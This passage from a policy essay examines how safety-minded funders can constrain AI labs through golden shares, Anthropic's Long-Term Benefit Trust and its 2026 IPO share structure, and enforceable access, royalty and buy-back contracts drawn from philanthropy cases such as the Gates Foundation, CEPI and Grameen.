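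### Would it work at an AI lab?

Fried and Reiter doubt that Hershey and Novo Nordisk offer much reassurance about AI labs. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, and they would breach it by choosing directors who put other aims ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first purpose is to give the company a stable basis, which it does largely by keeping control. Its other purposes are medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and scientific and social causes, which it funds with the company's dividends. The foundation and the other shareholders may disagree about who should run Novo Nordisk, but they all want it to make money.

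A safety funder can't count on that. It wants the power to delay a model that would sell well. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, a three-month delay would cost the lab $1.5 billion, not counting any customers who moved to a rival. Neither Hershey's trustees nor Novo Nordisk's foundation would normally have a reason to impose such a loss.

A veto over a few named actions requires much less agreement than control of a company's strategy. Hershey's trustees choose everyone on the board, so they need a view on almost everything the company does. The holder of a golden share can leave prices, products and hiring to the managers and still stop them from publishing a model's weights. The US government and Nippon Steel had different aims at Granite City, and the company gave way on that plant but continued to run the rest of its business.

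This reply works better for some vetoes than for others. Fried and Reiter point out that safety questions probably arise in many AI projects, so a veto over "safety and security" could cover a large part of what a lab does. A funder with a veto that broad would nearly control the lab's strategy, so investors would resist it. A veto limited to models that failed a specified test would have the same weakness as any trigger based on a test the lab runs itself.

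Unlike a steel plant, a lab's researchers can leave, so a veto over what happens to existing models is more dependable than a veto over research. The funder can stop the lab from publishing or selling a model's weights even if everyone who trained it resigns.

A safety funder should start by seeking a veto over actions that are rare, easy to recognise and hard to reverse. It could require its consent before the lab publishes the weights of a frontier model, transfers them to another company, abolishes its safety committee or changes the golden share itself. Founders give up little by accepting these limits while they have no plans to do any of those things. The funder should then try to add a right to delay any release for a fixed period if the lab has not passed agreed tests. Investors will fight this right hardest, because it covers decisions the lab will make several times a year.

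## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from its design to the 2026 listing

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold special shares that give it the right to choose most of the company's directors. The trust put no money into the company and has no claim on its profits. No funder has the right to choose these directors, so a safety funder who wants to influence the choice has to persuade the trustees.

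The idea for the Trust dates from when safety-minded investors mattered a great deal to Anthropic. The company wrote an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first funding round, which Jaan Tallinn led in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan.

### The 2023 design

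Five trustees run the trust. Anthropic wanted people who knew about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise and had no financial interest in the company. Its board spent a year choosing the first five: Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center; and three charity leaders, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

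Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's own, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as someone's grandchildren, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. This trust has none, so someone else has to be able to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They do not list donors without shares among those who can.

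The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created in 2023 at the end of its Series C funding round. The stock at first carried the right to elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three. A charter clause quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave the trust the right to elect a third director on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, two and a half years before the deadline. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust can now elect four of them.

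Anthropic's founders let control pass to the trust as the company succeeded, the reverse of the usual venture capital arrangement. They could offer this in 2023 partly because they gave up little at first.

### What the trust cannot do

Class T carries no right to dividends or to the proceeds of a sale. This helps the trust do its job, because its trustees don't lose money when a decision lowers the share price.

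The trust's lack of a veto is a more serious limit. The charter requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain major actions, but not to obtain its consent. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The 2024 version of the charter set the notice period for such a share transfer at five calendar days.

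If Anthropic planned to give a frontier model's weights to a business partner, the holder of a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel could refuse consent and wait to be sued. The trustees, by contrast, would have to ask their appointed directors to oppose the plan and replace any who disagreed. They would need suitable replacements ready, and those replacements would owe their duties to the company rather than to the trust.

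The trustees also have no authority over day-to-day management and strategy, according to Anthropic's S-1 (the registration document for its IPO), as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the trust to deal mainly with extreme events and long-range questions, such as making sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting market leadership above everything else.

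The trustees have a better right to information than most investors. They can ask for anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, and Morley and colleagues give only narrow examples of what Anthropic may withhold, such as customers' confidential information or material that would take a clearly unreasonable effort to produce. The standard venture agreement's exception for trade secrets is much broader.

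Until the IPO, it was also unclear how much a majority of the board could decide. An earlier version of the charter required extra approval for matters listed in a private agreement, either from 61 per cent of the directors or from the one director whom the preferred stockholders elected. The trust's directors, with three seats out of five (60 per cent) or four out of seven (57 per cent), would therefore have needed at least one more vote on those matters. This was probably intended, since 61 per cent is an unusual threshold.

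By October 2026 the charter no longer contained the rule. loops thought that the investors' rights agreement, also private, probably still gave the investors' director some special powers. The trust also appeared to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which could have limited its choice of directors. Anyone negotiating a similar trust should read these side agreements before relying on the charter.

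### The investor override

Anthropic's investors accepted the trust with an investor override, a rule that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change or end the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call it "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". Anthropic justified it by saying that people rarely get something like the trust right on the first try. The company could also change the trust with the trustees' agreement, and it expected changes would usually be made this way.

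Anthropic said in 2023 that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but it did not publish the figures. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and set them out in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. There were two routes to the necessary approval, and stockholders could use either:

| Votes needed to change the trust's powers | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
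|---|---|---|
| Route 1, in which all three groups must agree: | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, sold in 2021 | A majority | 50% |
| Later preferred stock with votes | A majority | 75% |
| Route 2: all voting stock together, except Class T | 75% | 85% |

If the seven founders held equal numbers of shares, any two of them could have blocked a change under the later version of the first route, because the other five would have held only 71 per cent of the founders' shares.

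Anyone with more than half of the Series A stock could also block the first route. That round raised $124 million, so shares that cost about $62 million in 2021 would have been enough. Later share sales did not weaken this right, because the Series A holders voted as a separate group. Few safety funders have ever had the chance to buy such a useful right. But the second route bypassed the Series A vote, and blocking it required more than 15 per cent of all the votes. After so many large funding rounds, the same investors probably had much less than that.

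Critics worried most about Amazon and Google. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon's contract caps its stake at 12 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported that Google held about 14 per cent and could not exceed 15. Together they could hold at most 27 per cent of the company, far less than 85 per cent. Neither route counted non-voting shares, so the two companies could not have used any they held.

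The charter also required 75 per cent of the directors to approve, which means four out of five or six out of seven, so the trust's own directors could have stopped an amendment. But this protection may have covered only the charter. The September 2026 version of the charter that loops read had no clause letting other shareholders override the trust, and it required the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. From this, loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Morley and colleagues had written that all the documents used "a single, harmonized set of processes", so the trust agreement probably contained the same percentages, but it may not have required the directors' vote.

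### Is the trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman had raised concerns before he saw any of these figures. In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he argued that nobody outside the company could tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A few investors might hold enough shares to reach the supermajority, and they might never need to use it, since trustees who knew they could lose their powers would avoid provoking anyone. He also took Anthropic's secrecy about the percentage as a sign that it might be embarrassing, because he thought publishing it would otherwise do the company little harm.

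Some readers objected to the word "powerless". One said it would be fair only if investors could easily stop the trust from doing its main job, for instance by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5 per cent. The same reader pointed out that an American president's veto is a real power even though Congress can override it. Another reader thought Anthropic might have been secretive because the trust was strong, and it did not want to advertise that to investors after the turmoil at OpenAI.

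Stein-Perlman became less worried once he had the figures. In the discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote tentatively that the thresholds now seemed "super reasonable". Someone had also told him that letting stockholders enforce a purpose trust was normal in Delaware, and that it mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an outsider he trusted read it and report any serious concerns.

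Fried and Reiter think the override makes an arrangement like Anthropic's workable, because investors who have some last resort will put billions into a company whose directors may act against them. On this view, a trust without an override would be stronger on paper, but a lab that needed a great deal of capital would be unlikely to agree to one.

An 85 per cent threshold gives trustees considerable protection in an ordinary dispute. If they insisted on delaying a product by a month, some investors would be annoyed, some would agree and many would not bother to vote. The threshold protects trustees much less in a crisis. If they dismissed a popular chief executive and the share price halved, the founders, staff and investors might all want the trust gone, and together they could reach 85 per cent. OpenAI's directors faced almost the same combined opposition in November 2023, and they gave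 way without any formal override. Stein-Perlman was right that the override could deter the trustees, but it would probably deter them most from their boldest actions.

### The founders take a majority

Anthropic filed for its IPO on 26 October 2026. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026) and announced two days later that the sale of 1.127 billion shares had closed (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers paid about $93.5 billion for shares that gave them almost no control over the company.

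The founders, by contrast, stood to gain extra votes. Ahead of the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for Dario Amodei and his six co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, the outlet's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported.

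Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the pricing, describes five classes of stock. Only Class A and Class N carry a share of the profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
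| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The trust elects most of the board, and in practice the founders elect the rest. Before the listing, the preferred stockholders had their own director. If the board keeps its seven seats, the trust will choose four directors and the founders three.

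*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the founders vote their single share. A majority decides, which currently means four of the seven founders. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A founder can give away 98 per cent of their own shares and still take part in the decision. The single share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days. With exactly three left, two people would control 50.1 per cent of the votes.

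The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards. This could suit a safety funder who trusts the present founders more than their eventual successors, but it would do little to reassure a funder who thinks the next few years matter most.

Charities can hold a large financial interest in Anthropic without having votes. The company put about 5 per cent of its stock, 846.8 million shares, into its own Public Benefit Fund. These Class N shares were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price but carry no ordinary vote. Rijo found in the exhibits to the S-1 that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

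### Who can overrule the trust now

After reading the S-1 in detail, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That power has therefore passed largely from the investors to the founders and employees.

The Series A holders seem to have lost their special position at the IPO, as early investors usually do, since none of the five classes gives them a separate vote. That loss also removed a protection for the trust.

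| Group acting without the trustees' consent | Could it overrule the trust from November 2025 until the listing? | Can it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | No, since they could hold 27% at most | No, their Class N shares have no ordinary vote |
| Every shareholder except the founders | Only with 85% of all the votes | No, they have at most 49.9% of the general votes |
| The founders alone | No | No, they need the employees |
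| The founders and the Series A holders | Only with 75% of the later preferred stock, or 85% of all the votes | No, the Series A vote has gone |
| The founders and the employees | Only with 85% of all the votes | Yes, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The middle column assumes that the trust agreement used the charter's percentages.

The founders' Class A shares add to their voting power. Each founder has about 240 million, for a total of about 1.68 billion. If 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, the founders own roughly 10 per cent of it. Class A is only part of the company's stock, so they hold at least a tenth of Class A and, in all, at least 55 per cent of the general votes.

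It would matter a great deal if a lab combined a founders' majority with an override based on general votes. Under an 85 per cent rule, founders with 50.1 per cent would need the support of about 70 per cent of Class A:

(85 − 50.1) ÷ 49.9 = 0.70

Under a 75 per cent rule they would need only half of it, and under a simple majority they would need no one else's votes. In all three cases, the other shareholders could not reach the threshold without the founders. A funder that negotiates an override should therefore exclude the founders' special votes from the count, or require a separate majority of the other shareholders.

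Requiring the employees' support makes the trust safer than leaving the decision to the founders. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they cared about safety, and they may know better than the trustees whether a worry is justified. If the trustees tried to stop a launch that the company's safety researchers also opposed, the founders might struggle to win the vote.

But most employees also own stock, and all of them work for the managers whom the trust's directors oversee. OpenAI's staff mostly sided with Altman in 2023, despite the nonprofit's safety mission. If both the founders and the staff opposed the trust, it would have little practical power even without the formal rule, so the rule perhaps adds less to the danger than it first appears to. The trustees therefore need to be on good terms with the staff well before any confrontation.

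The change also weakens Fried and Reiter's argument for the override. They defended it as protection for investors, but public shareholders can no longer use it and have to hope that the founders and employees will act for them if the trust damages the company. Both groups own a lot of stock, which gives them some reason to do so. But the founders have each promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which may make them more willing than ordinary investors to accept a fall in its price.

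### What the trust has done

Outsiders can judge the trust mainly by its appointments, which have often been late. It was due to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. By then two of the first five trustees, Matheny and Christiano, had left. That summer, Stein-Perlman complained in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the trust had replaced neither of them.

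Accounts differ on which of the later directors the trust chose. Anthropic said that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. loops also counts Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. Anthropic didn't say who had chosen Liddell when it announced his appointment, but there is little doubt that the trust did, because the common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei and the preferred stockholders almost certainly elected Yasmin Razavi.

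If this is right, the trust was slow to use its most important power. It could have elected a majority of the board from November 2024, but its directors could not have outnumbered the other three until Narasimhan joined 17 months later. Kreps then resigned in May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty on 7 October.

That left six directors, three chosen by the trust and three others. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. By leaving one seat empty, the trust gave Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the deciding vote in any dispute between its directors and the others. The seat stayed empty for more than four months while Anthropic prepared the listing that gave its founders their permanent majority.

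A body that exists for emergencies has to keep its seats filled, because emergencies can come at any time. This is true even though the trust's directors may have been happy with the founders' share, which left the trust's own right to elect directors intact, and may have had no disputes with Amodei that needed a vote. In its prospectus, Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which means a majority of the seats, filled or vacant.

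A negotiator could fix this fairly easily. The charter could let the trust's remaining directors cast the votes of any empty trust seat. It could also set a deadline for filling a vacancy, say 60 days, after which a named institution would choose the director.

Shah, who chairs the trust, is the only one of the first five trustees still there. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but he was no longer on Lichtenberg's list of trustees in late October. Anthropic also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June. Besides Shah and Bernanke, the October list included Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had just joined. The fifth seat was empty.

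None of these four made their name in AI safety. Christiano did, but he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its choice of directors supports him, since most are best known for running large companies. People with that background may be better than a researcher at standing up to a chief executive, and much better at finding a replacement, but they will also depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

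The late appointments and the long vacancy are evidence that the trust is weak, because filling seats is its main job and outsiders can see when it fails to do so. Its silence on particular models is much weaker evidence. Trustees who talked Amodei out of a risky launch would have good reasons not to announce it, and so would directors who let him know how they would vote. But the trustees would also have been silent if they had never objected to anything.

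On 30 November 2026, ten days after the IPO closed, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The trust exists to encourage such decisions, but because the chief executive wanted this delay, it shows only that the trust's directors did not block it. To show that the trust can steer Anthropic, the directors would have to insist on a delay he opposed, and the founders and employees would then have to leave the trust in place.

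## Contracting for one specific thing: access, licences, royalties and buy-backs

A funder that can't get a golden share may still get a contract for one specific thing. The lab might promise to give outside evaluators access to each new model 30 days before release, and the contract would set out what happens if it doesn't. Founders accept such terms more readily than a veto because they keep control of everything else. The promise also stays in force if later funding rounds dilute the funder's stake.

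Damages are a poor remedy when a lab breaks a promise to have a model tested, because they compensate for lost money and a funder that only wanted the test has lost none. Unless the contract sets a payment for breach or lets the funder act on its own, the lab can break its promise at little cost.

Charities that fund drug companies have long dealt with this problem. Like safety funders, they put in money early and want something that later investors, who put in far more, don't care about. A phone company in Bangladesh and a bank in Mexico show what can happen without an enforceable contract.

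### How the Gates Foundation's contracts work

The Gates Foundation attaches "global access" terms to its grants and investments. Its *Global Access Statement* requires companies to promptly publish what they learn and to sell the resulting products at a price that the people the foundation wants to help can afford. The foundation reports in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it has made more than 1,000 grants to companies, worth about $3.7 billion.

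Lawyers could dispute what an "affordable price" is, so some contracts of this kind define it. One clause in Law Insider's *Global Access Commitments Clause Samples* limits the price for charities and public buyers in poor countries to 30 per cent above the cost of production. It also requires the company to supply those buyers, on request, with up to 20 per cent of its annual unit sales. Anyone with the company's accounts could check both figures.

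When the foundation buys shares, its main remedy is a "withdrawal right", which makes the company buy it out after a serious breach. Law Insider's *Common use of Withdrawal Right Clause in Contracts* reproduces the version that the biotech company Visterra signed:

1. The right arises if Visterra misuses the money or materially breaches its access commitments, but not if the science fails.
2. Visterra must propose a way to put things right, and has a fixed number of days to do it.
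3. If it doesn't, it must buy back the foundation's shares or find someone else to buy them, at the original price or the market value, whichever is greater.
4. Until the foundation has its money, Visterra can't pay dividends or buy back anyone else's shares.
5. If Visterra goes public within 12 months at more than twice the buy-back valuation, it owes the foundation the difference.

Suppose the foundation paid $10 million for shares that are now worth $6 million. It would get $10 million back. If the company went public eight months later and those shares would have sold for $25 million, the company would owe the foundation another $15 million. This prevents a company from profiting by breaking its promise just before a listing to buy the foundation out cheaply.

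Other shareholders could still obstruct a buy-back where company law requires their approval. Law Insider's *Foundation Withdrawal Right Sample Clauses* includes a 2019 example from a German company whose shareholders, to address this, authorised the buy-back in advance for five years, promised not to revoke the authorisation, and agreed to renew it before any IPO.

Tax law makes the foundation's threat more believable. Its investments in companies must serve a charitable purpose. If they don't, according to ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation's health strategies*, it has an obligation as well as a right to take its money back, so managers can't count on its goodwill. A safety funder that is a private American foundation could invest under the same rules and cite the same obligation.

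But a withdrawal right is much weaker against a rich lab than against a small biotech company. In the earlier five-round example, the funder's remaining shares were worth about $5.5 billion, more than the lab spent in a year. Buying them back would strain the lab's finances, but the lab could find another investor to take them. The funder would then leave with a fair price, and the managers would no longer have to deal with an awkward shareholder.

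Two of the foundation's contracts partly solve this. Vir Biotechnology's access commitments remain enforceable after a buy-back, so the company can't pay to escape them. Atreca agreed that a breach would also give the foundation a licence to use its technology for the agreed charitable purposes.

A licence is a good remedy for a vaccine funder, because another manufacturer can then make the vaccine, but a licence to a lab's model would be a poor remedy for most safety funders. If the lab released a dangerous model without testing it, letting a second company use it would make matters worse. A safety funder could more sensibly ask for a licence to the lab's testing methods and safety tools, which other labs could then adopt.

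### When the foundation needed its terms

The Gates Foundation has enforced its contracts against small companies. In 2015 it sued Teachscape, a teacher-training technology company that had worked on one of its education projects. The contract barred Teachscape from seeking patents on the project's results without the foundation's consent. According to KEI's *Gates Foundation v. Teachscape*, the foundation alleged that Teachscape had asked for permission, been refused and applied anyway. The two sides settled the following month, and the foundation was happy with the outcome.

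The Gates Foundation also sued PnuVax, a Canadian company with a $30 million grant for a pneumonia vaccine, for allegedly spending the money on old debts, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation Sues Vaccine Grant Recipient*. The foundation had secured rights to some inventions at Zyomyx, which was developing HIV tests, and took them over when the company went bankrupt, The Nation's *Is the Shine Starting to Come Off Bill Gates's Halo?* reported. None of these companies had pulled ahead of its funder the way a successful AI lab does.

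The Gates Foundation bought $55 million of BioNTech's shares in 2019, a few months before the pandemic, and BioNTech then developed the first COVID-19 vaccine that American regulators approved. The foundation also held shares in CureVac, another German company working on a vaccine. It had bought those in 2015, for $52 million according to ImpactAlpha or $40 million according to The Nation.

Both investments came with access terms, but a spokesman told ImpactAlpha that the agreements "do not cover COVID-19 infection as a target condition". The contracts covered particular diseases, and the companies signed them before COVID-19 was known. The World Health Organization estimated that, by June 2021, low-income countries had received 0.3 per cent of all vaccine doses given.

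The foundation had paid to develop messenger RNA, a technology that could work against many diseases, but had secured access for only some of them. A safety funder could easily make the same mistake. A contract limited to "chatbots" or to a named, planned model won't cover whatever the lab builds three years later. A safer contract would cover every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, and any system built from one.

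A funder may give up even a well-drafted right when a bigger partner arrives. In July 2020, when the drug company GSK was about to invest in CureVac, the foundation agreed to release CureVac from its access commitments for some vaccines. GSK told The Nation that the release covered five diseases other than COVID-19. The release would take effect only when the GSK deal did, which suggests that GSK wanted it. The foundation may have judged that GSK's money and factories would do more good than the rights it gave up, but the public can't check this because the companies blacked out the names of the diseases.

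The foundation's work with the Serum Institute, an Indian vaccine maker, went much better. The foundation began funding a pneumonia vaccine there in 2008, on condition that poor countries could afford it. In 2020, UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, agreed to buy the vaccine at $2 a dose, a 43 per cent reduction. But Serum specialises in selling cheap vaccines in bulk to buyers like UNICEF, so its promise already suited its business, whereas COVID-19 vaccine makers would have had to turn away rich customers.

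### What CEPI got from Moderna

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays companies to develop vaccines against new diseases. The Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust, Norway and India founded it in 2017, partly to make sure that poorer countries would get those vaccines during an outbreak. In January 2020 it gave Moderna a grant to start work on a COVID-19 vaccine.

CEPI's head, Richard Hatchett, later said that global access had not been a condition of the grant. He said he would again give money without conditions, because providing small amounts quickly had been critical to getting the work started. The US government soon gave Moderna far more, also without conditions on access. According to Public Citizen, an American consumer group, Moderna could then dictate prices and give priority to rich countries.

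COVAX, the scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, eventually reached a supply agreement with Moderna. In October 2022, after demand had fallen, Gavi (2022), the alliance that managed COVAX, announced that the two sides had cancelled the remaining doses. They agreed instead on a way for poorer countries to get up to 100 million doses of an updated vaccine.

Hatchett had a reasonable argument for speed, since more people die with every week of delay in a pandemic. Few safety funders could make that argument. They usually have months to negotiate, and many won't mind if their terms delay a lab's work by a few weeks.

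CEPI got better terms from companies that needed it more. *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's COVID-19 Vaccine Development Agreements*, a 2022 independent review, found that CEPI's most favourable access terms were with smaller and newer biotechnology companies. CEPI acknowledges that its terms depend partly on the "relative leverage of the negotiating parties". Think Global Health's *Global COVID-19 Contract Conundrum* reports that Novavax, for instance, agreed to negotiate supplies with an international body and to charge a price that was "reasonable to achieve Equitable Access for populations in need". That price term is much vaguer than 30 per cent above cost, and an agreement to negotiate doesn't guarantee any doses.

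One of CEPI's strongest contract terms let it, in some circumstances, make CureVac share its vaccine technology with other manufacturers. CEPI had pledged the company up to $22.5 million. The Nation reported that shortly after Public Citizen drew attention to the clause, a new version of the contract appeared in which CEPI seemed to have waived it. CEPI didn't explain why. Its policy leaves specific terms to each negotiation, so a company that gains bargaining power can ask for softer ones.

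### A royalty without a say over the price

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, asked for a share of the sales of any drug its funding produced. It gave the drug company Vertex $150 million in total, according to Chemistry World's *'Venture philanthropy' model pays off with massive cash injection for charity*. Vertex developed Kalydeco, which treats the underlying cause of the disease in some patients, and later several related drugs. BioCentury's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, Royalty Pharma deal* (2014) reported that the foundation's royalties ranged from "single digit to sub-teen percentages" of net sales.

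In November 2014 the foundation sold most of its royalty rights to an investment company, Royalty Pharma, for $3.3 billion, and it later sold the rest. The law firm Mintz, which advised the foundation, puts the total proceeds at about $4 billion, or roughly 27 times what the foundation had given Vertex.

This was a very successful way to raise money for charity. Vertex couldn't dilute the royalty by issuing shares, and the foundation didn't need a board seat to collect it. According to Royalty Pharma, the royalties were also perpetual, so they wouldn't end when the drugs' patents expired.

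But a royalty gave the foundation no control over what patients paid. Kalydeco cost $300,000 a year or more, according to Common Dreams' *As Health Nonprofit Cashes In, Cystic Fibrosis Drug Remains Unaffordable for Most* (2014), and critics pointed out that the foundation earned more when the price was higher. With an 8 per cent royalty, for example, it would have received $24,000 a year per patient at that price. Halving the price would have halved its royalty income, unless more patients then took the drug.

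A safety funder with a royalty would have the same conflict of interest. If it had given a lab $30 million in return for 0.5 per cent of revenue, it would receive $50 million a year once revenue reached $10 billion. That could pay for a lot of safety research, but the funder would lose money whenever the lab delayed a popular model. It could avoid the conflict by having the lab pay the royalty to a separate research charity from the start. The royalty still wouldn't steer the lab, so the funder would need a different clause for that.

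### Telenor's promise to hand over control

Muhammad Yunus, the Bangladeshi economist who founded Grameen Bank, thought he had secured control of a phone company for the poor. In 1996 Norway's Telenor joined the nonprofit Grameen Telecom and two smaller partners to create GrameenPhone. Telenor initially held 51 per cent and Grameen Telecom 35 per cent, according to IFC's *Grameen Phone Bangladesh Ltd* (1997).

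Yunus said the two sides had agreed that GrameenPhone would have Bangladeshi management and a Bangladeshi majority within six years. Instead, when a Japanese partner sold its stake, Telenor paid $9.7 million to raise its holding to 55.5 per cent, at a price that valued the company at $216 million. Telenor's holding later reached 62 per cent.

GrameenPhone became the country's largest mobile operator, and Yunus asked Telenor to honour the agreement. "They say it's only an intention, not legally binding," the head of Grameen Telecom complained in CNNMoney's *Nobel winner at war with Norway partner* (2006). He said Telenor would never have got its licence without Yunus's support. By then Telenor had the licence and no longer needed that support.

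Yunus then offered more than $426 million for another 13 per cent, which would have given Grameen Telecom a majority, but Telenor refused to sell, according to The Financial Express' *GP owners set aside ownership row*. He had suggested he might go to court but backed away, while Telenor threatened to sue him if he kept disputing the agreement, The Daily Star's *Telenor warns Yunus over shareholder deal* reported. In 2024, 28 years after the original deal, Telenor still held 55.8 per cent.

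Yunus needed an option, which is a contract that lets its holder buy something later on terms fixed in advance. At the $216 million valuation, 13 per cent of GrameenPhone would have cost about $28 million. An option at that price would have saved Grameen Telecom almost $400 million, and Telenor couldn't have refused to sell. An AI founder who says a charity will control the lab "eventually" should be willing to sign an option with a date and a price formula. If the founder won't sign, the funder should assume the charity won't get control.

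### Two nonprofits that let investors in

The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS) gave up full control of its drug company to raise money. It spent decades studying MDMA as part of a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, and in 2014 it set up a wholly owned public benefit corporation to bring the treatment to market. Trials and launch preparations cost more than its donors could provide. In January 2024 the company, renamed Lykos Therapeutics, announced that it had raised more than $100 million from investors.

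MAPS kept slightly less than half of the stock. It also kept ten votes per share on certain matters and the right to appoint six of the eight directors, but four of those six had to be independent (MAPS, 2024), which left two seats for its own people.

MAPS founder Rick Doblin said Lykos's decisions "will not always be the decisions that the nonprofit MAPS would have made" as sole owner, according to Lucid News' *How MAPS PBC Became Lykos Therapeutics and Raised $100M*. He thought the public would lose most if the treatment failed to win approval for lack of money.

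It failed anyway. In August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve the treatment and asked for another large trial. Lykos cut about 75 per cent of its staff, and Doblin left its board, according to pharmaphorum's *Lykos co-founder Doblin to step down after MDMA setback*. BioSpace's *Lykos Loses Five Board Directors After FDA Rejection* reported that four independent directors and one MAPS appointee also left over the following months, and that MAPS filled its own two seats. In 2025 the billionaire Antonio Gracias bid $100 million for control of Lykos, in a deal that would have brought it closer to MAPS again (Hardman, 2025, *Billionaire Investor Antonio Gracias Plots $100M Lykos Takeover with Doblin's Backing*).

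Lykos never became successful enough to test whether MAPS could use its votes against investors' wishes, but its history shows that a nonprofit can lose control because it believes in the product. MAPS might have protected more of what it cared about by writing specific duties into the 2024 deal that would bind Lykos whoever appointed its directors, such as a limit on the treatment's price or a deadline for publishing trial results.

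Compartamos, a Mexican lender to the poor, did succeed. It began in 1990 with grants from donors, including CGAP, a microfinance centre housed at the World Bank. By 2007 a charity of the same name owned 39.2 per cent of the bank, and a fund run by the American nonprofit ACCION owned 18.1 per cent, according to *What Would Leland Stanford Do*, a paper published that June. Directors, managers and other private Mexican investors held about a third. Grants had paid for most of the charity's stake (CGAP 2007).

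In April 2007 the owners sold 30 per cent of the bank to the public for about $450 million. At that price the whole bank was worth $1.5 billion, around 250 times the $6 million they had paid. Private Mexican investors, including senior managers, received $150 million of the proceeds, according to MicroCapital. Most of the buyers were ordinary commercial investors.

Poor borrowers had paid for these profits. Estimates of what Compartamos charged them range from about 90 per cent a year, including tax, to more than 100 per cent. The journalist Salmon took CGAP's own review of the listing to mean that the gains had come at the borrowers' expense. Compartamos's defenders could reply that the profits helped it grow quickly, and it had 616,000 borrowers by the end of 2006.

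The two nonprofits together owned 57 per cent of the shares, and no outside investor had forced this on them. They either agreed with the high rates or chose not to fight them. CGAP, as a donor, had no votes and apparently no clause to enforce. If it had made its grants conditional on a maximum interest rate, it wouldn't have had to rely on the charities it funded to keep their priorities as they became rich.

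### Which terms held

Six of these terms came under enough pressure, or ran for long enough, to compare:

| Term | Could an outsider measure it? | Could the funder act alone? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's royalty from Vertex | Yes, as a percentage of sales | Yes, by suing for a known sum | The foundation sold it for about $4 billion |
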